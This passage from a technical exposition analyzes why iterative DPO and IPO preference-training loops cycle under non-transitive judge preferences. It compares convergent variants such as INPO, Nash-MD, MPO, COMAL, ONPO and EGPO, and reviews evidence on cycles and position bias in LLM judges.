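With a refreshed reference and on-policy sampling, IPO follows the same exact update as DNO. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by $\exp((P\pi_t)_i/\beta)$ and rescales. This update is called Hedge, or multiplicative weights. Liu and colleagues classify iterative IPO and SPPO, another self-play method, as forms of Hedge and report that their average iterate converges while the last iterate diverges. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, say the same of mirror descent, the wider family of algorithms that includes Hedge,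 whose policies cycle around the Nash policy.

The divergence takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose the Nash policy $p$ gives every answer some probability, as it does in the three-answer example. It then wins exactly half its comparisons against any policy. Substituting the update into the KL divergence from $p$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_t) = \log\sum_i \pi_{t,i}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(P\pi_t)_i - \frac12}{\beta}\right) \ge 0.$$

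The inequality holds because the policy ties with itself, so the exponents average to zero, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The policy therefore never gets closer to $p$ by this measure, and it gets strictly further away unless it is already a Nash policy. This holds from any starting point with full support and for any $\beta$, so it is stronger than local instability. The result covers IPO and exact DNO with a refreshed reference. DPO's scores are not linear in the policy, so the same proof doesn't apply to it.

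The average behaves better because the log-odds keep a running total. Add up the updates over $T$ rounds, write $\bar\pi_T$ for the uniform mixture of the $T$ policies, and compare two answers:

$$(P\bar\pi_T)_i - (P\bar\pi_T)_j = \frac{\beta}{T}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{T+1,i}}{\pi_{T+1,j}} - \log\frac{\pi_{1,i}}{\pi_{1,j}}\right].$$

The left side is the difference between the two answers' win rates against the average policy. If the policy keeps circling and its log-odds grow more slowly than $T$, the right side shrinks to zero. Every answer then wins about half its comparisons against the average policy, so the average policy is close to a Nash policy. The last policy, however, can be anywhere on the circle.

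Liu and colleagues know of no one who has put such an average of language models into practice.

The guarantee for averages doesn't apply to DPO. Its log-odds accumulate fitted scores, and answers whose scores are equal on average can still have different win rates against the average policy. In the limit cycle above, the average policy is uniform, which is the Nash policy only because the three margins are equal. The uneven cycle with links of 60%, 70% and 70% has a similar three-round orbit at $\beta = 0.1$ with a fixed reference. The average over that orbit gives each answer about a third of the probability, while the Nash policy is 40/40/20, and the best rival beats the orbit's average 53% of the time. Averaging still helps a great deal, since the best rival to each of the three individual policies wins about 60% to 70% of the time.

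### A cycle below a Condorcet winner

A judge can have circular preferences among poor answers and still prefer one answer to all the others. Suppose a fourth answer, W, beats each of the other three 60% of the time, while those three form the 80% cycle. W is then a Condorcet winner, and the only Nash policy always outputs W.

Training can converge despite the cycle, because the judge compares answers that the model generates. As the model generates W more often, the judge compares answers 1, 2 and 3 mostly with W, and all three lose most of those comparisons. Comparisons among the three, which cause the rotation, become rare.

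With four answers, a fixed uniform reference, on-policy sampling and $\beta = 0.1$, the resting point gives W about 95% of the probability and the other three answers 1.6% each. In the same linearization, the modulus for deviations among those three is 0.36, compared with 6.9 when W is absent. Starting from the uniform policy, the loop reaches this resting point in one round. With a refreshed reference, a policy that already produces W nearly every time moves even closer to always producing it, because each round multiplies the other answers' odds relative to W by $(2/3)^{1/\beta}$.

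W's margin matters, though. If W wins only 55% of the time, the resting point gives it 71% of the probability. The others are then common enough to keep rotating, and the modulus is 2.0.

Even when W wins 60% of the time, a loop with a fixed reference can fall into the three-round cycle if it starts near answer 1. Against answer 1, answer 3 has log-odds of 1.39 and W only 0.41. At $\beta = 0.1$, the next policy therefore writes answer 3 over 99.9% of the time. Later policies move to answer 2 and then back to answer 1, and W's probability stays below 0.01% throughout. With a refreshed reference, the loop should eventually escape the cycle in favor of W, because W's gains accumulate in every round, while the other three answers' gains and losses roughly cancel over each cycle.

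A cycle in the judge's preferences among answers to a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the loop will cycle on that prompt. Whether it does depends on whether the model writes those answers often enough, and whether it also writes another answer that beats them by a wide enough margin.

### Refitting a reward model gives the same loop

The policy follows the same map if the developer refits a BT reward model each round instead of having the judge label the policy's training pairs directly. In each round, the judge labels pairs drawn from the current sampling distribution $\mu_t$, and the reward model $r_t$ minimizes the usual loss on those labels. At the minimum, $r_t$ meets the same win-rate condition as $s(\mu_t)$, so the two sets of scores are equal apart from a constant. The policy that maximizes $r_t$ with the KL penalty is the round's reference multiplied by $\exp(r_t/\beta)$ and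 rescaled, which is the judge-labeled map. Chen and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their condition for the DPO optimum and the equivalence on which Rafailov and colleagues built DPO. In the six-round table, the refitted reward model would rank answer 3 first in round 1, then answer 2, then answer 1, and then repeat, so its rankings cycle across rounds even though no single ranking contains a cycle.

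The equivalence holds with unlimited data and exact optimization, provided both loops use the same sampler and judge. It fails if the reward model keeps pairs from earlier rounds, as in the theoretical algorithm of Dong and colleagues, because the fit then depends on a mix of old and new policies. It also fails if the developer uses the refitted rewards to pick a winner in each pair and trains on those hard labels, which pushes the policy further than the rewards warrant. With finite data, a reward model and a policy may also learn at different speeds. Swamy and colleagues' refitted reward model usually led to a single option, so an implementation can behave differently from the exact map.

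Freezing the reward does stop the cycling. If $r$ stays the same, the log-odds between two answers follow

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1,i}}{\pi_{t+1,j}} = \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{t,i}}{\pi_{t,j}} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_{{\rm ref},i}}{\pi_{{\rm ref},j}} + \frac{r_i - r_j}{\beta}.$$

Each pair of answers has its own equation, and no answer's gain depends on how common the others are, so nothing produces a rotation. The resulting policy can still be easy to beat, as in the earlier skewed fit.

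Refitting less often falls between the two. With a fixed reference, the exact loop reaches the optimum for the current reward in one round and stays there until the next refit, so refitting every ten rounds produces the same orbit at a tenth of the speed. With a refreshed reference, ten rounds on one frozen reward equal a single round with coefficient $\beta/10$, so the policy moves much further before the reward model is refit. Cycling therefore depends on whether the scores respond to the policy. Switching from a judge to a scalar reward model makes no difference if the developer retrains the reward model on fresh judgments every round.

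### Cycling in the HelpSteer simulations

Chen and colleagues also ran their HelpSteer simulations on the 118 matrices that contained a preference cycle, about 1.6% of the total. They left out another 2,455 matrices that were neither cyclic nor strongly transitive. For each setting, they measured how much each answer's probability varied over time after an initial period, which is zero for a loop that has converged.

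They ran IPO first. The average variation across the 118 matrices increased with $\alpha$ and with $\lambda/\beta$, as the theory predicts. Their oscillation theorem covers only the symmetric three-answer cycle, so this result suggests the behavior is not limited to that case. The variation also differed widely between matrices at the same setting. One likely reason is that a four-answer matrix counts as cyclic even if one answer beats the three in the cycle, and such a matrix can converge for the reason given above.

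In one figure, Chen and colleagues report that IPO on an example matrix keeps oscillating at $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\lambda/\beta = 0.4$. This is hard to reconcile with the linearized IPO map, which for that matrix has a modulus of at most about 0.91 at any resting point. Small oscillations around such a point should therefore die out within a few dozen rounds. The figure may be mislabeled. Their other oscillating example, at $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\lambda/\beta = 8$, does not raise this problem.

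The DPO simulations also oscillated more as $\beta$ fell and as $\lambda$ rose, but $\alpha$ made little difference on average. The instability condition may explain why. The reference refresh adds at most 1 to the condition's left side. The other term is 16 times as large for DPO as for IPO and quickly exceeds 1 as $\beta$ shrinks. That term is 48 for the 80% cycle with on-policy sampling and $\beta = 0.1$.

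Chen and colleagues then replaced the exact probabilities in two example matrices with estimates from five random labels per pair, drawn once and kept for the whole run. The cyclic example still oscillated, but runs with different draws were out of phase, so averaging 50 runs partly hid the oscillation. Averaging a benchmark score over thousands of prompts could hide cycling in a language model in the same way.

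With noisy labels, DPO sometimes oscillated on the strongly transitive example too. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences between the random draws and to DPO's stricter stability requirements. Sampling five labels can also create a cycle that the true preferences don't contain. The majority of five labels reverses a 73% preference about 12% of the time, and the example contains several such preferences and a tie, which five labels always break one way or the other.

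The simulations test the map on a wider range of matrices, but they provide little evidence about how often real judges cause cycling, because no annotator or judge model made the circular choices. The cycles exist only because the attribute used to compare the four answers changes at random from pair to pair. Ranking them on any single attribute would never produce a cycle.

The construction also excludes weak cycles. HelpSteer's attribute scores are whole numbers, and a difference of one point becomes a 73% preference, so every preference in a cycle is at least that strong. The simulations therefore can't test the prediction that DPO with a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.1$ becomes unstable at 54.3%. They also solve for the exact optimum over four answers in each round, which leaves out the unfinished training and sharing between prompts that could weaken or change the effect in a real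 language model.

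## Changes to the loop that make it converge

The plain loop cycles because each round responds too strongly to the answers the last policy wrote. A developer can weaken that response with the loop's existing settings or change the update. Most published changes use the squared IPO loss, because an exact IPO round has a simple formula based on win rates. The calculations below assume exact IPO-type rounds with randomly sampled labels, except where DPO is mentioned.

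### Anchoring the existing loop

Chen and colleagues prove that the IPO loop converges from any starting policy that gives every answer some probability if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\|S\|_2 < 1.$$

Here $S$ is $P$ minus 1/2 in every entry, as before, and $\|S\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $S$ can stretch a vector. Under this condition, each round multiplies the distance between any two policies, measured in log-probabilities, by at most the factor on the left. The last iterate therefore converges geometrically to a single policy. With fully on-policy sampling, that policy is the regularized Nash policy with $\tau = \beta(1-\alpha)$.

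The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-answer cycle, $\|S\|_2 = \sqrt3\,a$. For an 80% cycle with on-policy sampling and a fixed reference, the condition requires $\beta$ above 0.26, but small deviations from uniform decay when $\beta$ is above 0.17. At $\alpha = 0.9$ these thresholds are 2.6 and 0.40, so the condition becomes more conservative as the reference follows the policy more closely.

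It also becomes stricter as the number of answers $K$ grows. Chen and colleagues bound $\|S\|_2$ by $(K-1)/2$, which means a $\beta$ of about 250 for 1,000 answers and a fixed reference. If the judge is indifferent about most pairs, they count, for each answer, the other answers against which the judge has a preference, and replace $K-1$ with the largest count.

A different measure of distance removes the dependence on $K$. Suppose the log-odds of two policies differ by at most $D$ for every pair of answers. Their probabilities then differ by at most $D/2$ in total. If no preference is further than $m$ from 1/2, the gap between any two answers' win rates changes by at most $\lambda m D$. After one round, the log-odds therefore differ by at most $(\alpha + \lambda m/\beta)D$, and the loop converges from any start if

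$$\beta(1-\alpha) > \lambda m.$$

Since $m$ is at most 1/2, a fixed reference with $\beta$ above 0.5 is enough for any judge and any number of answers.

Chen and colleagues report that a parallel analysis of DPO leads to the same qualitative conclusions. In the three-answer example, DPO's local thresholds are four times those of IPO. For the 80% cycle, $\beta$ must be above 0.69 with a fixed reference and above 1.6 at $\alpha = 0.9$. Above these thresholds, the loop is guaranteed to converge only if it starts close to the uniform policy.

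Adding off-policy data lowers $\lambda$, which allows a smaller $\beta$, but it also changes the policy the loop converges to. That policy is a penalized best reply to the sampling mixture, so it may lose to other policies. At $\lambda = 0$, no feedback remains to cause a cycle, and the fixed source determines the outcome. In the 80% cycle, if the source is the earlier 50%, 25% and 25% sampler, IPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a fixed uniform reference settles at 28%, 13% and 59%.

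### A loss with two anchors: INPO

A fixed reference with a small $\beta$ gives a target close to the original game's Nash policy but makes the steps too large. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates the step size from the target by penalizing distance from the fixed reference with a coefficient $\tau$, which sets the target, and distance from the latest policy with a coefficient $\beta$, which sets the step size.

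They derive the update from online mirror descent. In round $t$, the policy's objective is its win rate against $\pi_t$ minus $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})$. Maximizing this outright is the same as a round of fixed-reference IPO with $\beta = \tau$. Mirror descent instead replaces the objective with its linear approximation at $\pi_t$ and subtracts $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$. The solution is

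$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\beta}\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y)^{\tau/\beta}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi_t)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the same as Chen and colleagues' IPO map with $\alpha = 1 - \tau/\beta$ and on-policy sampling. Raising $\alpha$ alone makes the loop less stable, but INPO raises $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together so that $\beta(1-\alpha)$ stays equal to $\tau$. In the 80% cycle with a uniform reference and $\tau = 0.1$, a small deviation grows by a factor of 1.73 each round at $\beta = 0.1$, which is the plain fixed-reference loop. At $\beta = 0.4$, it shrinks to 0.87 times its size each round. The target is the same in both cases.

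To train a language model on this update, Zhang and colleagues compare two answers so that the normalizing constant cancels. Define

$$h_t(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \frac{\tau}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y')} - \Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\beta}\Big)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}.$$

For the exact update, $h_t(y,y')$ equals the difference between the two answers' win rates against $\pi_t$, divided by $\beta$. Estimating those win rates would take many calls to the judge for every answer. The INPO loss needs only a winner and a loser:

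$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_t(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The constant $1/(2\beta)$ works because both answers in each pair are drawn independently from $\pi_t$, so averaging over opponents and labels turns individual verdicts into win rates. Expanding the squares shows that this loss and the one with the true win rates differ only by an additive constant, so they have the same minimizer.

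In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead generated eight answers per prompt, used a knockout tournament to pick the best and worst, and trained on that pair. The tournament needs 11 comparisons rather than the 28 required to judge every pair, but the selected answers are no longer independent draws from $\pi_t$, so the equivalence no longer holds exactly.

For exact updates, they prove that the last iterate approaches the regularized Nash policy $\pi^*_\tau$:

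$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) \le \Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\beta}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_t) + \frac{8C^2}{\beta^2}.$$

The proof assumes that no policy in the run changes any answer's log-probability by more than $B$ relative to the reference. With a constant $\beta$, the last term leaves some error. If $\beta$ grows in proportion to the round number, the bound after $T$ rounds is $32C^2/(\tau^2(T+1))$, where $C$ is the larger of $B\tau$ and 1. At $\tau = 0.1$ and $C = 1$, the bound is 800 after the three rounds that Zhang and colleagues ran, which is too large to be useful for a run of that length.

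Liu and colleagues give a faster convergence rate for the same update. If $\beta$ is constant and at least $\tau + 1/(2\tau)$, each round multiplies the KL divergence from the regularized Nash policy by at most $1 - \tau/(2\beta)$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the smallest allowed $\beta$ is 5.1, which guarantees that the divergence halves every 70 rounds. In the 80% cycle, the much smaller $\beta = 0.4$ would halve the divergence in two or three rounds.

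Language-model runs use much smaller values. Liu and colleagues set $\tau/\beta$ to 1/3, following the INPO paper, and used a $\beta$ of 0.002 or 0.1. At that ratio their guarantee starts at $\beta = 1.5$. Real training stops well short of the exact update, so these runs may still be stable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Sampling from a mixture: Nash-MD and IPO-MD

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed with the regularized game, changes the opponent as well. Each round forms a geometric mixture of the latest policy and the reference, then improves on that mixture:

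$$\pi'_t \propto \pi_t^{1-\tau/\beta}\,\pi_{\rm ref}^{\tau/\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi'_t(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi'_t)}{\beta}\right).$$

INPO starts from the same mixture but measures win rates against $\pi_t$. Measuring them against the mixture makes the analysis easier. The regularized Nash policy's payoff against any opponent, including $\pi'_t$, is at least 1/2. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the normalizing constant adds at most $1/(8\beta^2)$ to the error. Together these facts give

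$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) \le \Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\beta}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_t) + \frac{1}{8\beta^2}.$$

With a growing $\beta$, the last iterate again converges at rate $1/T$, but without any assumption about $B$. Nash-MD also does slightly better than INPO in the 80% cycle. At $\tau = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it multiplies a small deviation by 0.82 per round, compared with 0.87 for INPO.

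The samples are hard to draw. Zhang, Yu and colleagues point out in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that nobody can normalize the mixture over every possible answer. Munos and colleagues sample from an approximation instead, and it is unclear how much of the guarantee still holds.

IPO-MD, which Calandriello and colleagues introduced in 2024, also draws both compared answers from a geometric mixture, but trains with the ordinary IPO loss and a fixed reference. Let $\kappa$ be the reference's weight in the mixture. At $\kappa = 0$ the method is online IPO, whose resting point is the regularized Nash policy. For larger $\kappa$, the resting point follows from the IPO formula:

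$$\pi \propto \pi_{\rm ref}\exp\!\left(\frac{P(\cdot\succ\mu)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \mu \propto \pi^{1-\kappa}\,\pi_{\rm ref}^{\kappa} \propto \pi_{\rm ref}\exp\!\left(\frac{(1-\kappa)\,P(\cdot\succ\mu)}{\beta}\right).$$

By the second formula, the mixture $\mu$ is a regularized Nash policy with penalty $\beta/(1-\kappa)$. The trained model is a best reply to that mixture, so a developer who deploys the model does not deploy the equilibrium. The mixture still adds stability, because exact rounds converge geometrically if $(1-\kappa)m < \beta$, by the distance argument above.

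### A reference that stays put and then moves: MPO and COMAL

A regularized Nash policy doesn't guarantee a 50% win rate against every rival. By its definition, a rival $\pi'$ can beat it with probability up to

$$\frac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

This limits rivals that stay close to the reference. It says little about a rival that writes an answer the reference almost never produces.

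Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), from Wang and colleagues, and the Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm (COMAL), from Liu and colleagues, remove the bias by moving the reference. Both keep the reference fixed until the policy reaches the regularized Nash policy, then make that policy the new reference and repeat. Wang and colleagues call the reference a magnet and solve each regularized game with magnetic mirror descent, whose exact update is the INPO update with different notation for the step size. COMAL uses INPO itself.

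If $\pi_n$ is the reference after $n$ moves, the next one satisfies

$$\pi_{n+1}(y) \propto \pi_n(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi_{n+1})}{\tau}\right).$$

The plain loop with a refreshed reference has the same formula except that it measures win rates against the old policy. That difference reverses the earlier divergence proof. If $p$ is a Nash policy of the original game that gives every answer some probability, the same substitution now gives

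$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{n+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_n) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{n+1}\,\|\,\pi_n).$$

Every move therefore brings the policy closer to $p$, for any $\tau$. If $p$ gives some answers zero probability, the left side is at most the right side, so the policy still never moves away from $p$.

Both papers prove that the last iterate converges to a Nash policy of the original game, but neither main theorem gives a convergence rate for the moves. Liu and colleagues require that some Nash policy give positive probability to every answer the starting model can write. Real prompts rarely meet this requirement, because a language model gives some probability to nonsense, and a Nash policy gives none to answers that lose to every other answer. Wang and colleagues require only that the starting policy give every answer some probability. Solving each game exactly would take infinitely many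 rounds, so both papers also extend their results to approximate solutions.

Liu and colleagues tested COMAL and several other methods on a problem with three answers, a, b and c. The judge prefers b to a 90% of the time, c to b 90% of the time, and a to c 80% of the time. The unique Nash policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, and every method started from a policy that gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. They measured the equilibrium gap, which is zero only at a Nash policy.

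Iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave one answer almost every time. Iterative IPO and SPPO spiraled outward around the Nash policy. In the plots, the gaps for these three methods stay in the tenths. INPO converged, but to a regularized Nash policy, so its gap leveled off above zero. COMAL's gap fell by roughly ten orders of magnitude over about 4,000 iterations.

The game meets the full-support requirement, so the theorem predicts that COMAL will succeed. The table shows what moving the reference does in this game at $\tau = 0.1$, assuming each regularized game is solved exactly.

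| Policy | a | b | c | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 50% | 30% | 64% |
| First regularized Nash policy | 27.5% | 28% | 44.5% | 53% |
| After one move of the reference | 36% | 24% | 40% | 52% |
| After two moves | 38% | 26% | 36% | 51% |
| Nash policy | 36% | 27% | 36% | 50% |

INPO with these settings would stop at the second row.

The choice of $\tau$ affects the inner rounds and the moves in opposite ways. In the 80% cycle near the uniform policy, with the best $\beta$ for each $\tau$, the figures are:

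| τ | Inner rounds to halve the error in one regularized game | Moves of the reference to halve the distance to the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | about 420 | under 1 |

An intermediate $\tau$ takes the fewest total rounds. In their larger language-model experiments, Liu and colleagues moved the reference after each full pass through the prompts, which took six rounds, without checking whether the inner game had converged.

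### Prediction and extra steps: ONPO and EGPO

COMAL measures win rates against the next policy, which takes many inner rounds to find. Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), the method in Zhang and colleagues' paper on optimistic mirror descent, predicts them from the previous round. It keeps an auxiliary policy $\pi'_t$ and makes two updates:

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi'_t(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi_{t-1})}{\beta}\right), \qquad \pi'_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi'_t(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi_t)}{\beta}\right).$$

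ONPO makes two updates per round. The first uses the last round's win rates as a forecast of this round's and produces the policy that writes the answers. The second uses the actual win rates to update the auxiliary policy. Both train on the same labeled pairs, so ONPO doubles the training per round but not the labeling. It has no fixed reference, and its target is the Nash policy of the original game.

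Zhang and colleagues prove that the average iterate's duality gap shrinks as $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for ordinary mirror descent. In this symmetric game, the duality gap is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate against it exceeds one half. Their bound is $4\sqrt D/T$, where $D$ is the largest KL divergence between any policy and the starting one.

The $\sqrt D$ in the theorem's bound cannot be right when $D$ is large. Suppose one answer always beats the others, which tie among themselves, and the starting model writes it with probability $e^{-100}$. A probability that small is plausible for any particular long answer. Then $D$ is 100, and the theorem's step size corresponds to $\beta = 2$. The answer's odds grow by a factor of $e^{1/4}$ per round, so it stays rare for almost 400 rounds. A rival that always writes it beats the average policy over those rounds nearly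 every time, so the gap is close to 1, but the theorem's bound is 0.1. The standard argument for this kind of update gives a bound of about $4D/T$, which fits the example. With three answers and a uniform start, this bound guarantees that no rival wins more than 55% of the time after about 44 rounds, compared with 220 rounds for Hedge.

The last iterate of ONPO converges geometrically if the Nash policy is unique and $\beta$ is at least 8. The Nash policy is not unique if it uses an answer that has a paraphrase the judge treats identically, because the policy can split that answer's probability between the two wordings in any proportion. The rate of convergence also depends on the game. In the 80% cycle at $\beta = 8$, halving a small deviation from the Nash policy takes about 3,000 rounds.

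An extragradient method replaces the forecast with a trial step. It updates the current policy, measures win rates against the updated policy, then uses those win rates to take the real step from the original policy. Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO), from Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), does this for the regularized game, where its last iterate converges geometrically. Each round requires labels for answers from two policies. Liu and colleagues also describe language-model versions of optimistic updates and of Mirror-Prox, a close relative of the extragradient method.

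In the 80% cycle, one round of plain IPO with a refreshed reference and $\beta = 1$ increases a small deviation by 1.5%. A COMAL move with $\tau = 1$, an extragradient round without the reference penalty, and an ONPO round each reduce it by about 1.5%.

An extragradient round of this kind is the same as two on-policy IPO rounds with a single reference, followed by a refresh, so iterative DPO can get a similar effect by refreshing its reference less often. For DPO at $\beta = 1$ in the 80% cycle, refreshing every round makes a small deviation grow by 22% per round, while refreshing every second round shrinks it by 13% over two rounds. This works only if the loop is stable while the reference stays fixed, which for exact DPO in this cycle requires $\beta$ above 0.69.

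| Method | Change to the loop | Target | Iterate and rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored IPO | Smaller α, larger β or more off-policy data | Regularized Nash policy if sampling is on-policy | Last, geometric | A contraction condition |
| INPO | Loss pulls toward the latest policy and a fixed reference | Regularized Nash policy | Last, 1/T or geometric | Bounded log-ratios for 1/T; large enough β for geometric |
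| Nash-MD | Opponent is a mixture of policy and reference | Regularized Nash policy | Last, 1/T | Exact sampling from the mixture |
| IPO-MD | IPO on answers from a mixture | Best reply to a regularized Nash policy | Last, geometric | (1−κ)m < β |
| MPO | Reference stays put, then moves | Nash policy | Last; geometric within each game, no rate for the moves | Start gives every answer some probability |
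| COMAL | Reference stays put, then moves | Nash policy | Last; geometric within each game, no rate for the moves | A Nash policy that uses every answer |
| ONPO | Forecast of the next win rates | Nash policy | Average, 1/T; last, geometric | Unique Nash policy and β ≥ 8 for the last iterate |
| EGPO | Trial step before the real one | Regularized Nash policy | Last, geometric | Exact updates, small enough steps |

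All the rates assume exact rounds.

### Speed against dependence on the reference

A stronger pull toward a fixed reference makes the loop settle sooner, but also increases the reference's influence on the result. The next table shows INPO on the 80% cycle with the earlier 60/30/10 reference, again with the best $\beta$ for each $\tau$.

| τ | Regularized Nash policy | Best rival's win rate | Rounds to halve a small error |
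|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63%, 26%, 11% | 61% | under 1 |
| 0.1 | 51%, 19%, 30% | 60% | 4 |
| 0.01 | 35%, 31%, 34% | 51% | about 400 |

At $\tau = 1$ the loop converges almost immediately, and answer 1 prevails because the reference already gave it the highest probability. The judge treats the three answers symmetrically, so answer 2 would have prevailed if the reference had given it the highest probability. Reducing $\tau$ to 0.1 adds only a few rounds but barely improves performance against the best rival. Almost all of the improvement comes at $\tau = 0.01$, where convergence is about a hundred times slower.

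As with a frozen reward, anchoring can hold back an answer that the judge clearly prefers. Suppose the judge prefers one of two answers 60% of the time, but the reference generates that answer only once in a thousand samples. With $\tau = 0.1$, the regularized Nash policy multiplies the preferred answer's odds by $e$, so the model generates it only 0.3% of the time. MPO and COMAL multiply the odds by $e$ again with each further game they solve, and the preferred answer becomes the more likely of the two in the seventh game.

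The starting model still matters under a moving reference when there are several Nash policies. For example, if the judge rates every pair of answers a tie, the policy never leaves its starting point. A moving reference also doesn't limit how far the model can drift from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues keep a fixed reference in INPO partly to avoid the over-optimization that this drift allows.

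## Whether judges' cycles are preferences or measurement error

The modified loops treat the judge's cycles as real preferences, and in the three-answer example they settle on a mixture of the answers. If people's preferences really are circular, the mixture is a reasonable target, and a scalar fit loses information by discarding the cyclic part. But if the judge got one of the three comparisons wrong, one answer is the best, and a policy that follows the mixture produces it only a third of the time. In that case, discarding the cyclic part corrects an error.

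Even when a cycle is a measurement error, fitting a scalar score corrects it only if the correct comparisons outweigh the mistaken one. Suppose answer 1 is the best and answer 3 the worst. The judge correctly prefers 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, each 80% of the time, but wrongly prefers 3 to 1 80% of the time. If all pairs are sampled equally often, the fit gives all three answers the same score. If the judge instead prefers 3 to 1 only 55% of the time, the fit recovers the correct ranking.

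### How often LLM judges cycle

Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for cycles on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). For each instruction, they took answers from three models and had a judge compare every pair. They measured the judge's preference by the probabilities it gave to the two answers' labels, ran each comparison twice in each order, and averaged the results.

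Their main measure treats a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie and counts inconsistent ties as violations, such as when A beats B but both tie with C. They also report results without the tie band, where essentially all the remaining violations are strict cycles.

| How close the three models are | GPT-4-Turbo, all violations | GPT-4-Turbo, strict cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, all violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo, strict cycles |
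|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One far ahead of two close ones | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two close ones far ahead of the third | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a strict cycle 25% of the time, so both judges are far more consistent than chance. GPT-4-Turbo produces strict cycles on 2 instructions when the models are far apart and on 23 when they are close. Two answers from the same policy are probably more alike than answers from different models, so the last row is likely the most relevant to iterative DPO.

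GPT-3.5-Turbo is the weaker judge, yet it has few strict cycles. Xu and colleagues suggest that once they average out its position bias, its verdicts depend on other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A low cycle rate is therefore not evidence of good judgment, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer never cycles.

### What position bias can explain

Position bias easily produces cycles if the judge sees each pair in only one order. Suppose that coming first adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds of winning. Without this bias, answer 1 leads answer 2 by 0.2, and answer 2 leads answer 3 by 0.2, so answer 1 leads answer 3 by 0.4. If the prompts show 1 before 2, 2 before 3, and 3 before 1, the judge prefers whichever answer comes first, with probabilities of about 67%, 67% and 52%. These preferences form a cycle, even though the judge's underlying scores rank the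 answers 1, 2, 3.

Averaging over both orders removes this cycle. If an answer's true advantage is $d$ and coming first adds $b$, then

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(d+b)+\sigma(d-b)\big] > \tfrac12 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad d > 0.$$

This holds even if $b$ differs from pair to pair. A bias of this form therefore can't explain the cycles in the table, which remained after averaging. It still distorts the size of each preference, so the averaged data can violate the BT model even when they contain no cycles.

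The cycles nevertheless occur mostly where the order of the responses changes the judge's favorite. Xu and colleagues called an instruction consistent if the judge kept the same favorite in all three pairs when the two responses were swapped. For the closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo was consistent on 217 instructions, and its preferences were non-transitive on only one of them. They were non-transitive on 67 of the other 588, including 22 strict cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on more than 96% of instructions.

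Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias and the judge's own reasoning both contribute to non-transitivity. In this comparison, the evidence for the role of reasoning is a single instruction. The evidence for position bias is also weaker than it looks, because a judge is most sensitive to order when the answers are close. Suppose a judge prefers an answer 99% of the time when that answer comes first and 2% of the time when it comes second. The average is 50.5%, so a tiny error of any kind can reverse the averaged preference.

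They also tried five other prompts on the closely matched models. The table shows violations counted without the tie band. In the last two rows the judge could declare a tie, so the counts may include inconsistent ties.

| Prompt | Consistent instructions | Violations on consistent instructions | Violations on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 217 | 1 | 22 |
| Direct verdict with a checklist | 227 | 0 | 23 |
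| Reasoning first | 301 | 1 | 46 |
| Reasoning first with a checklist | 268 | 5 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 210 | 5 | 87 |
| Reasoning first with a checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 10 | 129 |

Having the judge reason first made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but doubled the violations, possibly because after reasoning it puts nearly all its probability on one answer. When the verdict flips with the order, the average would then be almost exactly 50%, and very small differences would determine which answer counts as preferred. The checklist alone made almost no difference.

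### Single votes and estimated probabilities

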